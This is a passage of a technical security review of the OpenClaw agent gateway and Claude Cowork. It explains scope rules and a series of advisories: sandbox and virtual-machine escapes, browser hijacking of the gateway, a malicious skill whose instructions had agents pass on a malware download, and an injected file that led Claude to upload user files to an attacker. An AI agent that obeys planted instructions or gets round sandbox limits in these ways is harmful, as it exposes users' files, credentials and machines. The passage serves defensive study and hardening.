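| Gateway-authenticated, trusted proxy without a scope header | `operator.write` |
| Gateway-authenticated, trusted proxy with a scope header | The scopes in the header |

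If the caller has a named role, the gateway then removes any permissions the role does not allow. For instance, a person with a read-only role keeps only `operator.read` on a route that starts with `operator.write`.

A program that logs in with the shared token still receives `operator.write` on an ordinary plugin route, even if it asks for less. OpenClaw documents this as the default and tells plugin developers not to assume that a gateway-authenticated route gives them administrator rights.

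A developer who needs those rights can opt a route into a broader setting. OpenClaw's *Admin HTTP RPC* describes one such plugin, which lets other software manage the gateway through ordinary web requests. Once the operator enables it, anyone with the shared token has full operator access to a fixed list of gateway methods. If the operator turns off gateway authentication, the route is open to anyone who can reach it.

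OpenClaw uses a much narrower credential for plugin pages that appear as tabs in its web interface. When such a page uses a gateway-authenticated route, the browser receives a short-lived signed cookie tied to one plugin and one route. The cookie grants only `operator.read` and cannot be used to make changes.

### The route that could start an agent

The gateway also has a web route that runs a single tool without a model choosing it. OpenClaw had intended this route for a limited set of tools, but GitLab's *GHSA-943q-mwmv-hhvh* (2026) reports that it also accepted the tools that start new sessions and send messages to existing ones. A caller with a gateway login could use them to create agent sessions or steer those already running. The flaw affected versions before 2026.2.14 and has a severity score of 8.8.

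The caller in this case had a valid login, so the fault lay in which tools the route offered. An agent session can use tools that the route does not offer, so blocking the shell tool on the route achieves little if the caller can start an agent and ask it to run the same command.

The advisory covers a second problem that made such an attack easier. Clients using ACP, a protocol that connects code editors and other programs to agents, could automatically approve requests for risky tools. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25115 · Npm · Openclaw* traces this to a text-matching rule that could mistake a risky tool for a safe one. After the fix, the client automatically approves only requests it can confidently identify as reading or searching. According to the advisory, the main danger is to misconfigured or exposed gateways, and it recommends making the gateway reachable only from its own machine.

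To close the route, OpenClaw (2026) added a deny list on February 13 with four tools: the two session tools, the tool that manages the gateway, and the WhatsApp login. It has since extended the list to tools that delete or move files, apply patches, create scheduled jobs, or relay commands to nodes. The list's entry for starting sessions describes spawning an agent remotely as remote code execution.

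With a deny list, any new tool is available on the route until somebody adds it to the list. OpenClaw partly compensates for this weakness by reserving three of the most powerful tools for the owner: scheduled jobs, gateway management and node commands. Other callers cannot use them on this route even if the operator removes them from the list.

### How the gateway calculates a caller's scopes

OpenClaw now calculates the scopes of an operator connection from four sets:

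- $D$, the scopes that someone approved for the caller's device.
- $I$, the identity grant, which consists of scopes that the gateway's configuration assigns to a named person. It applies only if a trusted proxy or Tailscale, a private networking service, has verified who the person is.
- $H$, the scopes listed in the request header.
- $R$, the scopes that the person's role allows.

Some scopes include others. Besides `operator.read`, `operator.write` in OpenClaw's rules includes `operator.talk` (for voice sessions) and two narrower scopes, `operator.sessions.read` and `operator.sessions.write`. The last of these lets people work in their own sessions without access to the rest of the gateway. `operator.read` includes `operator.sessions.read`. If $\overline{X}$ means a set $X$ together with every scope it includes, then the caller's final scopes are

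$$S = (\overline{D} \cup \overline{I}) \cap \overline{H} \cap \overline{R}$$

The device and identity scopes are combined, and the header and role can then only remove scopes from that set. If the person has no role, no scopes are removed on that basis. A missing header also removes nothing, but a header that is present but empty removes all scopes.

The overlines are necessary because the plain sets can give the wrong answer. If a caller has `operator.write` and the header lists only `operator.read`, the plain sets have no scope in common. With the included scopes filled in, the caller keeps `operator.read`.

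Suppose a teammate connects through a trusted proxy from a laptop approved for `operator.read`. The configuration grants the teammate `operator.write`, and the teammate's role also allows it. The proxy's header, however, lists only `operator.read`. Leaving out the prefix `operator.` for brevity, the device and identity scopes combine to

$$\overline{D} \cup \overline{I} = \{\text{read}, \text{write}, \text{talk}, \text{sessions.read}, \text{sessions.write}\}$$

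The header allows only $\{\text{read}, \text{sessions.read}\}$, so the intersection leaves those two scopes. The role permits both, so it removes neither. The teammate can view status and conversations but cannot send a message to an agent.

In another case, a maintainer uses a device approved for `operator.pairing`, and the configuration grants the maintainer `operator.admin`. There is no header. The role allows `operator.read`, `operator.write` and `operator.approvals`. Before the role applies, `operator.admin` gives the maintainer every scope. Afterwards,

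$$S = \{\text{read}, \text{write}, \text{approvals}, \text{talk}, \text{sessions.read}, \text{sessions.write}\}$$

The maintainer can run agents and approve commands but cannot change the configuration. The maintainer also loses `operator.pairing`, even though someone approved it for the device, because the role does not include it.

OpenClaw has several rules to stop people bypassing this calculation. An identity grant lasts only for the connection and does not change the scopes stored for the device. On gateways with roles, people who log in with a verified identity do not receive reusable device tokens, because those tokens are not tied to a person and could be used to avoid the role's limit. When an administrator changes someone's role, the gateway closes that person's connections, and the new limit applies when they reconnect.

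### The shared-token exception

The shared token does not identify a person, so its holder receives no identity grant and has no role. Three kinds of web route restore the full default set of scopes for that holder: the OpenAI-compatible API routes, the tool-invocation route, and the routes for reading session history. Scopes therefore do little to restrain a token holder on the tool-invocation route, which makes that route's deny list more important.

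The same token grants only `operator.write` on an ordinary plugin route. On the gateway's main connection, a client with the token but no trusted device identity cannot claim administrator scopes for itself.

To give a status page read-only access, an operator needs to use a login that identifies the page, such as one through a trusted proxy, instead of the shared token. The gateway can then apply a narrower set of scopes.

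### What a particular request requires

For some methods, the required scope depends on the parameters, meaning the details sent with the request:

- An ordinary agent turn requires `operator.write`, but a command that starts or resets the session through the same method requires `operator.admin`.
- Deleting a session requires `operator.write` if the request covers only archived sessions, and `operator.admin` otherwise.
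- Reading the voice settings requires `operator.read`. Including the secrets in the answer also requires `operator.talk.secrets`.
- Starting an ordinary session of one's own requires only `operator.sessions.write`, but choosing a node on which to run its commands requires `operator.admin`.

Some requests also need a second check, because the decision depends on information that only the handler looks up. For example, a caller with `operator.pairing` can ask to approve another operator's device, but unless the caller also has `operator.admin`, the handler lets them approve only scopes they already hold. Approving a node involves a similar check.

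Developers can easily omit this second check when they add a chat command. They added the allowlist command, which changes who may contact the agent, without requiring `operator.admin`. According to GitLab's account of the flaw, four comparable kinds of command already required it.

### A malicious plugin does not need a scope

The fixes to plugin routes protect the gateway when a malicious caller sends a request to a benign plugin, but they do not help if the plugin itself is malicious. A malicious plugin can bypass the router, where the gateway checks scopes, and start a program with the rights of the gateway's account on the machine.

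OpenClaw regards this as part of the design. GitLab's *GHSA-ff98-w8hj-qrxf* (2026), an advisory about a function that lets plugins run commands, clarifies that such commands fall within the trusted boundary. A plugin must also declare in its manifest, a file describing the plugin, that it uses certain reserved functions. OpenClaw says these declarations prevent accidental use and "are not a sandbox". The narrow cookie for plugin pages has the same limitation. It keeps the shared token away from the page but does not separate one plugin from another.

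OpenClaw would have to run a plugin in a separate process, with a restricted account and its own credential, to enforce scopes against the plugin's own code. Currently, the operator's main protection is deciding whether to install the plugin.

### The fake finance skill

Skills require a similar decision, although they consist mainly of instructions for the model. Suwansathit and colleagues examine a skill called yahoofinance that a user published on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry. It supposedly provided financial data, but its instructions listed a required helper program and where the user could download it. The helper was malware, and the skill had no finance functions.

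When an agent loaded the skill, the instructions entered the prompt with the same standing as text from the operator. The agent could then pass them on to the user as an ordinary installation step. If the user ran the program, the attacker gained control of an account on the user's machine without going through OpenClaw's exec approvals, which apply only to commands that the agent runs. Suwansathit and colleagues describe the attack in their abstract as running entirely within the model's context, but in their detailed account the user has to start the program.

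They argue that the underlying mistake was to assume that any installed skill reflects the operator's wishes. The versions they studied did not check a downloaded skill against a signature or a list of file hashes, so the platform could not detect tampering. But a signature would not have stopped this skill, since its publisher wrote the malicious instructions and could have signed them. Suwansathit and colleagues classify 28 of their 470 advisories under plugin and skill distribution, including a critical one about a plugin that could write files outside its own folder during installation.

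### Install policies and allowlists

OpenClaw now treats ClawHub and its own catalogue as trusted sources for plugins. A plugin from anywhere else triggers a warning, and an automated installation stops unless the operator has explicitly accepted the source. ClawHub packages don't trigger this warning, whatever they contain. OpenClaw separately warns about ClawHub releases that look suspicious, but it does not scan plugins for dangerous code and block them during installation.

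Operators who want a stricter check can write an install policy. This is a program on the operator's own machine that examines a plugin or skill after the download and before the installation continues. It also runs for skills from ClawHub, and gives one of three answers:

- Allow, and the installation goes ahead.
- Warn, and the installation stops until the operator types the name of the plugin or skill to confirm. The gateway then runs the policy again before continuing. Automated installations from the command line can accept warnings in advance with a special option.
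- Block, which the operator cannot override during the installation.

If the policy program fails, the installation stops. OSV's *CVE-2026-41377* (2026) shows the risk of continuing after a failed check. Before version 2026.3.31, a failed security scan did not block a plugin's installation, so an operator who ignored the warning could install unchecked code.

How well an install policy protects users depends on what its program checks. A program that scans code for dangerous functions would probably have missed the finance skill, because the harmful part was a paragraph telling a person to download something. Requiring confirmation whenever a skill refers to an outside download might have caught it, but would also interrupt the installation of many legitimate skills.

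The operator can also keep an allowlist of plugins that the gateway may load. This prevents an unexpected plugin from running but does not protect against a listed plugin that becomes malicious in a later version. Updates come from the source the operator originally chose, without a new warning about it. OpenClaw therefore recommends pinning each plugin to an exact version and reading its unpacked code before enabling it.

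OpenClaw monitors skill folders and loads edited instructions at the agent's next turn, so anyone who can write to one of those folders can change the agent's instructions without an install or update.

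## Tool sandboxes and the ways their isolation failed

An injected instruction or a malicious skill can do less damage when the agent's tools run in a sandbox. OpenClaw's built-in sandbox is a container, a group of ordinary processes to which the operating system shows only part of the machine. OpenClaw supports Docker, the best-known program for creating containers, and an alternative called Podman.

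Processes in a container share the host's kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel isolates them in several ways, and an operator can remove each kind of isolation with a single setting:

| What the container isolates | How | What removes the isolation |
|---|---|---|
| Files | The container has its own file system and cannot see the host's | A bind mount, which makes a host file or folder visible inside |
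| Network | The container has a separate network, or none | Host networking, which lets it reach services that accept only local connections |
| System calls (requests from a program to the kernel) | A seccomp profile blocks dangerous calls, and an AppArmor profile limits what programs may access | Setting either profile to "unconfined" |

Many bind mounts are harmless and simply give an agent the files it needs. The most dangerous one exposes the Docker socket, the file through which programs send commands to Docker. Docker normally runs with root privileges, so a process that can reach the socket can tell Docker to start another container with access to the whole host disk.

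### Docker settings that went unchecked

Operators can change all these settings in OpenClaw's configuration. Up to version 2026.2.14, OpenClaw copied the values straight into the instruction that creates the container. According to Suwansathit and colleagues, the code assumed the values came from a trusted operator. One of the project's tests even used the Docker socket as its sample bind mount.

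According to GitHub's *GHSA-W235-X559-36MG* (2026), this could go wrong if an attacker influences the sandbox settings or an operator pastes in a configuration from an untrusted source. Suwansathit and colleagues also mention a malicious plugin, a tampered configuration file and an agent session that can write to the configuration. The flaw probably adds little to these last three, because a plugin already has the gateway's rights and anyone who can rewrite the configuration can turn the sandbox off. A pasted configuration is more worrying because a line that mounts one extra folder is easy to overlook and the sandbox still appears to be on.

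OpenClaw's fix in version 2026.2.15 added 691 lines, including a new 208-line module that validates sandbox settings, and removed 6. Suwansathit and colleagues conclude from the ratio of added to removed lines that the isolation had come entirely from Docker's defaults. The line count alone is weak evidence, since patches often include tests, but OpenClaw had no earlier check to correct and had to write the module from scratch.

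The module refuses bind mounts of the Docker socket, system folders such as `/etc` and `/proc`, and any parent folder containing a forbidden path. According to OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-27002* (2026), OpenClaw now rejects host networking and unconfined profiles when it validates the configuration, enforces its rules again when it creates the container, and reports dangerous settings in its security audit.

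### Limits of a forbidden list

The February check relied on a list of forbidden values, which omitted the Docker setting that lets one container join another container's network. Before version 2026.2.24, a sandbox configured this way could reach services inside the other container, according to VulnCheck's *OpenClaw - Sandbox Network Isolation Bypass* (2026). VulnCheck scores the flaw 9.3 out of 10, assuming that an attacker needs no privileges, although in its own description a trusted operator chooses the setting.

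The February list of paths also left out the places in a user's home folder where programs store credentials. OpenClaw now blocks eight of them, including those for SSH keys and Amazon cloud credentials. The published list does not include `~/.openclaw`, where OpenClaw keeps its own configuration and state, so the check may not block that mount.

Suwansathit and colleagues argue that a longer list of forbidden shell commands is the wrong defence, but they recommend a list of forbidden bind mounts, along with no network access by default. This difference is defensible because sensitive folders are easier to list than dangerous commands. A list of permitted folders would still be safer, because it would exclude any folder nobody had thought about. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, company administrators can set such a list for Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop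 agent for office work.

### Files copied out of OpenShell

OpenClaw can also run tools in OpenShell, a sandbox system from NVIDIA that may be on a different machine from the gateway. The agent's files then have to move between the gateway and the sandbox. In `mirror` mode, OpenClaw copies them in both directions.

Copying a file out of a sandbox is risky if a program on the host later runs it. GitLab's *GHSA-42mx-vp8m-j7qh* (2026) describes such a case. It affected operators who had enabled workspace hooks, which are scripts that the gateway runs automatically. A file from the sandbox could become one of these hooks, and the gateway would run it on the host the next time the gateway started.

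The first fix excluded only hooks from copying. According to the maintainers' assessment in OSV's *GHSA-cwf8-44x6-32c2*, version 2026.3.28 was still vulnerable because the copying code could follow a symbolic link (a file-system entry that points to another location) out of the shared folder. Version 2026.3.31 was the first release to keep symbolic links out of copies in both directions.

### Claw Chain

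Three weeks later, OpenClaw had to repair its connection to OpenShell again. The data-security company Cyera had reported four flaws to the maintainers in April 2026 and published them in May as *Claw Chain* (2026). OpenClaw patched all four in version 2026.4.22, according to The Next Web's *Four OpenClaw flaws let attackers steal data, escalate privileges, and plant backdoors*.

| Flaw | What went wrong | What an attacker could do | Cyera's score |
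|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-44113 | OpenClaw checked a path before reading, but the path could change in between | Read host files outside the shared folder | 7.7 |
| CVE-2026-44112 | OpenClaw made the same mistake when writing | Change host files, including configuration | 9.6 |
| CVE-2026-44115 | The command check missed text that the shell replaces with environment values | Obtain keys and tokens | 8.8 |
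| CVE-2026-44118 | OpenClaw accepted a caller's own statement that it was the owner | Control the gateway's configuration and scheduled jobs | 7.8 |

The attacker first needs code running in the OpenShell sandbox. Cyera lists prompt injection, a malicious plugin and other compromised input as ways to get it there. Prompt injection is more relevant than a malicious plugin, because an OpenClaw plugin already runs inside the gateway's process. From the sandbox, the attacker could read credentials and other files on the host, claim the owner's rights, and then change the configuration to keep that access.

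Both file flaws are race conditions. OpenClaw checked that a path stayed inside the shared folder and then used the path in a separate step. If an attacker put a symbolic link in the path after the check but before the use, OpenClaw would read or write outside the folder. It used its own rights, which were broader than the sandbox's, so it acted as a confused deputy.

OpenClaw now verifies the file it has actually opened before a read returns any contents, according to OSV's *GHSA-5h3g-6xhh-rg6p* (2026). For writes, GitHub's *GHSA-WPPJ-C6MR-83JJ* (2026) lists several changes, including refusing to write through symbolic links and using functions restricted to the shared folder.

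The ownership flaw resembles the forged exec approvals that OpenClaw fixed in February. In both cases, the gateway accepted a value from the caller that it should have determined itself. The caller also needed a valid token, which an attacker could perhaps have obtained through one of the other flaws.

The write flaw was in OpenClaw's integration with OpenShell, although Cyera describes it as a race "in the OpenShell sandbox". GitHub lists only OpenClaw's package as affected, and the fix changed OpenClaw's file bridge, the code that moves files to and from OpenShell. The record for the read flaw identifies the same package and bridge. The other two flaws were in OpenClaw's command check and its internal tool connection, neither of which is part of OpenShell. Updating OpenShell alone would therefore not have fixed any of the four flaws.

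The severity of the write flaw is harder to settle. Cyera scores it 9.6, while OSV's *GHSA-wppj-c6mr-83jj* (2026) lists 5.3 and 6.0 on two versions of the standard scale. The lower scores reflect that the race is hard to win and that an attacker can change data but not read it. However, the 5.3 also rests on the assumption that the damage stays within a single security authority, which seems wrong for a write that leaves a sandbox, so 5.3 is probably too low.

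Cyera also reports that one scanning service found about 65,000 OpenClaw servers reachable from the internet and another found about 180,000. The full chain probably threatened far fewer, because the file flaws affect only gateways that use OpenShell. But gateways without a sandbox were no safer, since an attacker who gained access to one would already be on the host.

### When OpenClaw uses a sandbox

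Sandboxing is still off by default in OpenClaw, and its sandboxing guide warns that a sandbox is "not a perfect security boundary". The guide to tool permissions lists full access without a sandbox as a common pattern for a personal agent. It suggests a sandbox with read-only tools for a family or work agent, and a sandbox with no file or shell tools for a public agent.

An operator can turn sandboxing on for every session, or for every session except the main one. If the main session is exempt, group chats run in a sandbox while the operator's own chat runs on the host. Each session can have its own container, or several can share one.

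A separate setting controls what the sandbox can do with the agent's workspace, the folder where the agent normally keeps its files:

- `none`, the default, gives the tools a separate workspace and hides the agent's.
- `ro` lets the tools read the agent's workspace but not change it. OpenClaw also disables its file-editing tools.
- `rw` lets the tools read and change it.

An attacker with write access can escape the sandbox even if the container has no flaws. An unsandboxed session may later read or run a file that a sandboxed session has changed, much as the gateway ran the copied hooks.

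OpenClaw can also use another machine as the sandbox and run shell commands and file tools there over SSH. This keeps the tools away from the gateway's files, but the commands run with whatever rights the SSH account has. If those rights are broad, this setup moves the risk to the other machine without reducing it much.

### Sandboxes required by role

On a team's shared gateway, OpenClaw can require a sandbox for everyone with a particular role. In its example configuration, guests and maintainers use the same agent, but sessions that guests create always run in a sandbox, even if the agent's own sandbox setting is off. Maintainers can run commands on the host.

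OpenClaw gives each person a separate sandbox and workspace, which all of that person's sandboxed sessions share. It also reduces `rw` access to `ro` in these sessions to prevent one guest from leaving a file in the agent's workspace for another guest's session to pick up.

Before a session first runs, the gateway records who created it and whether it needs a sandbox. Nobody can remove that requirement later, even by changing the creator's role, and any runs the session delegates inherit it. A guest cannot start a run in a colleague's unsandboxed session, even if the colleague has invited them.

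If the required sandbox cannot start, the session fails instead of falling back to the gateway or a node, and elevated mode cannot override this. This prevents an attacker from getting onto the host by crashing the sandbox, but it also means guests cannot run commands while Docker is down.

An administrator can give a sandbox the agent's GitHub login, but OpenClaw refuses if all sessions share that sandbox.

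A required sandbox contains the session's shell commands and file tools. The documentation lists five paths that it does not contain, and tells administrators to deal with them before admitting anyone they would not trust with the gateway's machine:

- Code Mode, with its default executor, runs code inside the gateway's own process. OpenClaw recommends switching to the QuickJS executor.
- Command-line agents used as model backends, such as Claude CLI, run on the gateway's machine and manage their own tools and sandboxing. An administrator can exclude them through the role's model policy.
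- Cloud workers that run whole agent turns receive the agent's shared GitHub login, even if the administrator has kept it out of sandboxes.
- Permission to view other people's sessions gives access to complete shared transcripts from every agent, including the output of tools.
- When the gateway publishes work to GitHub for a user, it uses a shared account. The resulting pull request may also start automated workflows.

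Code Mode and the command-line agents are the most serious gaps, because both run on the machine that holds the gateway's credentials. A guest whose role requires a sandbox might still be able to run code on that machine until an administrator changes the executor and the model policy.

### Claude Cowork's virtual machine

A virtual machine has its own kernel, so it usually isolates programs more strongly than a container does. Claude Cowork runs code in a Linux virtual machine on the user's Mac or Windows computer. The user chooses which folders the virtual machine can access, and login credentials stay in the host's keychain.

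Anthropic originally ran Cowork's entire agent inside a virtual machine, so no program outside the machine could exempt the agent from its restrictions. But Cowork became unusable whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the agent loop, which handles the conversation and calls the tools, onto the host and left only code execution inside the machine. Anthropic considers the effect on security minimal, because the virtual machine still controls which files and network addresses the code can reach.

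That assessment fits shell commands better than file tools. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*, Cowork now reads and writes files directly on the host, where its own permission checks restrict it to the folders the user has connected. A mistake in those checks could expose the user's other files without an escape from the virtual machine. OpenClaw keeps its file tools inside the sandbox, but its file bridge had a similar weakness. When Cowork's virtual machine is unavailable, shell commands fail instead of running on the host. The same happens in OpenClaw when a required sandbox is unavailable.

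Data can also leave a sandbox whose isolation works as designed. In one attack that an outside researcher reported to Anthropic, a malicious file in the user's folder contained instructions and the attacker's key for Anthropic's API. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files to the attacker's account. Cowork's network filter allowed the upload because it went to Anthropic's address, which Cowork needs to function.

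Anthropic added a proxy that accepts API requests only if they carry the virtual machine's own session token. This is close to Hardy's remedy for the compiler at Tymshare, because permission now depends on the credential in the request as well as the name of the destination.

### Does an attack from the host count?

On Windows, a host service passes commands to Cowork's virtual machine after checking that the calling program carries Anthropic's signature. SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026) reported in July that researchers at the security company Armadin had used this service to run commands as root in the virtual machine and remove its network limits. Anthropic had replied in March that the attack did not qualify as a security issue, because the attacker must first be able to run code on the host.

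The reply is persuasive about rights on the host. Despite the headline, the attack starts on the host and moves into the virtual machine. Malware running under the user's account can normally read the user's files already, and nothing in SiliconANGLE's article suggests that Armadin gained further rights on the host.

But the need for local code cannot be Anthropic's only test. NVD's *CVE-2026-44470* describes a flaw in the same Windows service that also required a local user, and Anthropic fixed it in version 1.3834.0. MITRE's *CVE-2026-44470* (2026) cites a security advisory for it. The flaw let an ordinary user create files with the rights of SYSTEM, one of the most powerful Windows accounts, which could lead to control of the whole computer. The two decisions are consistent if Anthropic's test is whether the attacker gains rights on the host.

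A flaw in the Mac version fits that test less well. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-7574*, Cowork did not verify the contents of its virtual machine's disk image before starting the machine, so a program with the user's ordinary rights could alter the system inside. Like Armadin's attack, this one begins with code on the host and interferes with the virtual machine. The entry shows that vulnerability databases record such flaws, though a CVE number does not prove that Anthropic accepted the report.

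The reply also overlooks what an attacker gains inside the virtual machine. Anthropic's documentation confirms that endpoint detection tools, which companies use to spot malware, cannot monitor activity inside it. Malware that moves its work there, with root rights and unrestricted network access, would be harder to detect even if it gained no new rights on the host. The service also relied on each calling program to stay within its own session, so other sessions may have been at risk.

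The reply also doesn't cover attacks that begin inside the virtual machine. The Next Web's *Anthropic's Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* describes one in which researchers at Accomplish AI used a Linux kernel flaw to reach SSH keys and cloud credentials on the host Mac. Anthropic has since made cloud execution the default for Cowork, according to TechRadar's *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot*, so the risk to the user's own computer now mainly affects people who still run Cowork locally.

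## Browser sessions and web pages that reached the gateway

A malicious web page can attack an agent platform without first getting code into a sandbox. On OpenClaw, it can do this through two kinds of browser session. The first is an ordinary browser in which the operator manages the gateway through the Control UI, a web page the gateway serves. This browser is a client of the gateway and holds operator scopes, so an attacker who gets into its connection gains authority over the gateway. The second is a browser that the agent uses as a tool to read pages and click on things. An attacker who takes over this browser gains the accounts signed in there.

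### A website that guessed the password

By default, the gateway accepts connections only from its own machine, through the address localhost. The command-line program and the Mac app connect this way, so OpenClaw's developers relaxed several checks for local connections. But scripts on a web page run in the visitor's browser, so their connections to the gateway also come from localhost.

Browsers normally limit what a page from one site can do to another. Luz (2026) explains in *OpenClaw Vulnerability* that they do not stop a page from opening a WebSocket, the long-lived type of connection the gateway uses. The browser reports the page's origin (the address of the site it came from), but the gateway has to decide whether to accept the connection.

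Luz's team at the security company Oasis Security found that any website could take over a gateway protected by a weak password. The flaw is commonly called ClawJacked, as in Security Affairs' *ClawJacked flaw exposed OpenClaw users to data theft*. A script on the website connected to the gateway and guessed passwords. The gateway did not limit or log failed attempts from localhost, and the team managed hundreds of guesses a second. After a correct guess, the script registered as a new device, which the gateway approved without asking the user because the request was local. The script then had administrator rights and could instruct the agent, read the configuration and logs, and list the paired nodes.

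The gateway checked the origin of some browser connections. But a client states its own type when it connects, and the gateway skipped the check for some types, according to OSV's *OpenClaw's browser-origin WebSocket auth hardening gap could enable loopback password brute-force chains* (2026).

Luz considers the result equivalent to a full compromise of a typical developer's workstation, while the maintainers call the flaw "serious, but conditional". The attack worked only if the gateway used a guessable password. At 300 guesses a second, a script could try 100,000 common passwords in under six minutes, but trying every combination of eight lowercase letters would take about 22 years, so a long random token was safe from this attack.

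OSV lists scores of 7.5 and 5.7 on two versions of the severity scale. The 5.7 score is for a local attacker who already has some privileges and cannot read any data. This attack starts from a website and can read the gateway's configuration, so 7.5 seems closer.

OpenClaw released a fix within a day, in version 2026.2.25. The gateway now checks the origin of every browser that connects directly and limits password guesses from browsers, even on localhost. It also no longer pairs browser clients silently, except for the Control UI.

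Other parts of the gateway still treated location as proof of identity. oolong-tea-2026's blog post *Eight Critical Bugs, One Day* describes reports that one researcher filed on March 19, 2026. According to these reports, the gateway treated a request as local if it named a host in Tailscale's domain, even though the caller supplies that name. The gateway also silently approved requests for wider scopes from a local Control UI, and a caller could avoid the limit on password guesses by adding a device identity to the handshake. The researcher rated every bug at least 9 out of 10 and proposed a fix for each. According to the post, at least four are harmless on a gateway with the default, local-only setup.

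### A link that gave away the token

NVD's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), published on February 1, describes a vulnerability that could expose even a random gateway token. The Control UI can connect to a gateway at another address, and it accepted that address from the link that opened the page. It then connected immediately and sent the gateway token stored in the browser.

An attacker could steal the operator's authentication token by getting the operator to click a link, or to visit a page that opened it, according to OSV's *OpenClaw/Clawdbot has 1-Click RCE via Authentication Token Exfiltration From gatewayUrl* (2026). With the token, the attacker could log in to the operator's gateway, turn off its sandbox and run commands on the machine running it. The attack worked even if the gateway accepted only local connections, because the operator's browser could connect to both the attacker's server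 and the gateway. The flaw has a severity score of 8.8.

Since version 2026.1.29, the Control UI asks the user to confirm a new gateway address before connecting. Two weeks later, OpenClaw fixed a similar flaw in the agent's tools by restricting the addresses that a tool call could specify. Confirmation is more flexible, since a user may have a good reason to connect to a new gateway, but it relies on the user recognising a wrong address.

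OpenClaw also reduced the token's exposure in the browser. Before version 2026.3.7, the Mac app put the gateway's token and password in the Control UI's URL, and the Control UI then saved the token in permanent browser storage, according to Miggo's *GHSA-rchv-x836-w7xp*. According to OpenClaw's *Control UI*, the page now keeps a token only for the current tab session and does not save passwords.

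### Scopes that clients declared for themselves

The gateway should not grant a scope just because a client requests it, but on some connections it did.

GHSA-qjpc-qf9m-xwmr describes a flaw that affects gateways behind a trusted proxy. According to Corgea, a teammate with restricted access could open a Control UI connection with a new, unapproved device identity and request the `operator.admin` scope. The gateway accepted the requested scopes before tying them to an approved device or to the proxy's rules. The teammate could then use administrator methods until the connection closed or the gateway checked it again. Version 2026.5.18 fixed the flaw, and GitLab dates the advisory July 2, 2026.

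The proxy had correctly identified the teammate to the gateway, but the gateway let the teammate set their own permissions. The advisory excludes Control UI sessions that use the shared token or password, because OpenClaw already treats those users as trusted operators.

OpenClaw had corrected the same mistake on other connections:

- Up to version 2026.3.11, some backend programs could log in with the shared token or password, without a device identity, and keep the scopes they had declared. Averlon lists this flaw at the maximum severity of 10.
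- Before version 2026.3.22, Control UI sessions behind a trusted proxy could do the same if they had no device identity, according to OSV's *OpenClaw's Trusted-proxy Control UI sessions retain privileged scopes without device identity* (2026).
- Version 2026.3.28 still let other kinds of client behind a trusted proxy keep their declared scopes, according to OSV.

Each fix covered one combination of login method, client type and device identity, and left another open. OpenClaw's plugin routes needed repeated fixes for much the same reason.

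GitLab's *OpenClaw has a Trusted-proxy Control UI pairing bypass* (2026) reports that a client behind a trusted proxy could skip the device check by falsely identifying itself as the Control UI. The gateway did not require the operator role for this exception, so an unpaired client could connect as a node and send node events.

Another flaw made the gateway skip its origin check when a request arrived with a trusted proxy's headers, according to OSV. A page from an untrusted site could therefore connect through the proxy, use the visitor's identity there and obtain `operator.admin`. This attack required no password guessing, unlike the one that Oasis found. The flaw has a severity score of 8.1.

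### What a browser has to prove now

The origin check stops a page on another site from using the visitor's browser to reach the gateway, but it does not stop a program outside the browser, which can put any origin in its requests. Operators who open the Control UI from an unusual address may have to add that address to the list of allowed origins.

The device key a browser uses in the handshake is harder to imitate. A new browser needs a one-time pairing approval, even on the operator's own Tailscale network.

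The key also makes it harder to open the Control UI from another computer. Browsers provide the necessary cryptographic functions only on encrypted pages and on localhost. According to the copy of OpenClaw's documentation in openskynet, a fork of the project, the gateway by default rejects Control UI connections without a device identity. An operator therefore has to set up encryption before connecting from another computer. A compatibility setting relaxes the device identity requirement for localhost but does not bypass pairing.

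Under OpenClaw's current rules, when a paired browser reconnects and asks for wider scopes, the gateway stores the request and grants the scopes only if someone with authority over them approves it. The Control UI also has a button for requesting administrator access. The gateway ties that request to the browser's key and sends the new token only to the waiting connection. If the user's role does not allow administrator access, the gateway refuses the request immediately. It checks the role again after approval, in case it has changed.

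These approvals could lock out a solo operator whose only browser has limited scopes. OpenClaw therefore lets someone at the gateway's machine open the Control UI with full administrator rights, using a command or the graphical setup. The command creates a short-lived, single-use code that becomes tied to that browser's key. A local connection alone does not qualify. This is a better test than the one Oasis defeated, because a website can open a local connection but cannot normally run a command on the machine.

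### Why a signed-in browser is so valuable

When a user logs in to a website, the site gives the browser a session cookie, a value that the browser sends back with each later request. The site recognises the user by this cookie, so it usually does not ask for the password again. Anyone who controls the browser can therefore act as the user on every site where a session is open. Someone who copies the cookies can often do the same from another computer.

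Browsers prevent one website from reading another's cookies. The Chrome DevTools Protocol, an interface for inspecting and controlling Chrome, bypasses this separation because developers need to examine any page. OpenClaw has used this protocol to let agents control Chrome, so an attacker who reaches that connection can read cookies and run code across tabs.

Suwansathit and colleagues count ten advisories about browser tools among the 190 in their February 2026 snapshot, six of them rated high. The flaws include control endpoints without authentication, file uploads and downloads that could reach outside the intended folder, and missing protection against requests from other websites. The researchers consider unauthenticated browser access a compromise of the whole agent. This probably overstates the danger for a separate browser with no signed-in accounts, but may understate it for one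 signed in to the user's email and bank.

### Browser controls without a login

One of these endpoints belonged to the Browser Relay, which connected OpenClaw to the user's own Chrome through an extension. The relay checked that a connection came from the same machine but did not require a secret or check the origin. With the extension active, a website could read cookies from the user's other tabs and run code in them, according to GCVE's *OpenClaw's Browser Relay /cdp websocket is missing auth* (2026). Version 2026.2.1 added both missing checks.

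A second endpoint on the relay stayed open to any program on the same machine until version 2026.2.19. OSV's *OpenClaw has auth inconsistency on local Browser Extension Relay /extension endpoint* (2026) states that the fix requires the gateway token on both endpoints and keeps the location and origin checks as "defense-in-depth, not as authentication".

Websites could also send commands to the service that runs the agent's separate browser. Before OpenClaw version 2026.2.14, a malicious page could open tabs, stop the browser or change its cookies, according to GCVE's *OpenClaw affected by cross-site request forgery (CSRF) through loopback browser mutation endpoints* (2026). In cross-site request forgery, one site makes the visitor's browser send an unwanted request to another service. The attacking page does not need to read the reply, because the request itself makes the change.

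Several other controls were open mainly to programs on the same machine:

- Before version 2026.2.12, a route for browser actions did not require authentication. Mondoo's *CVE-2026-28485* also mentions attackers on the local network.
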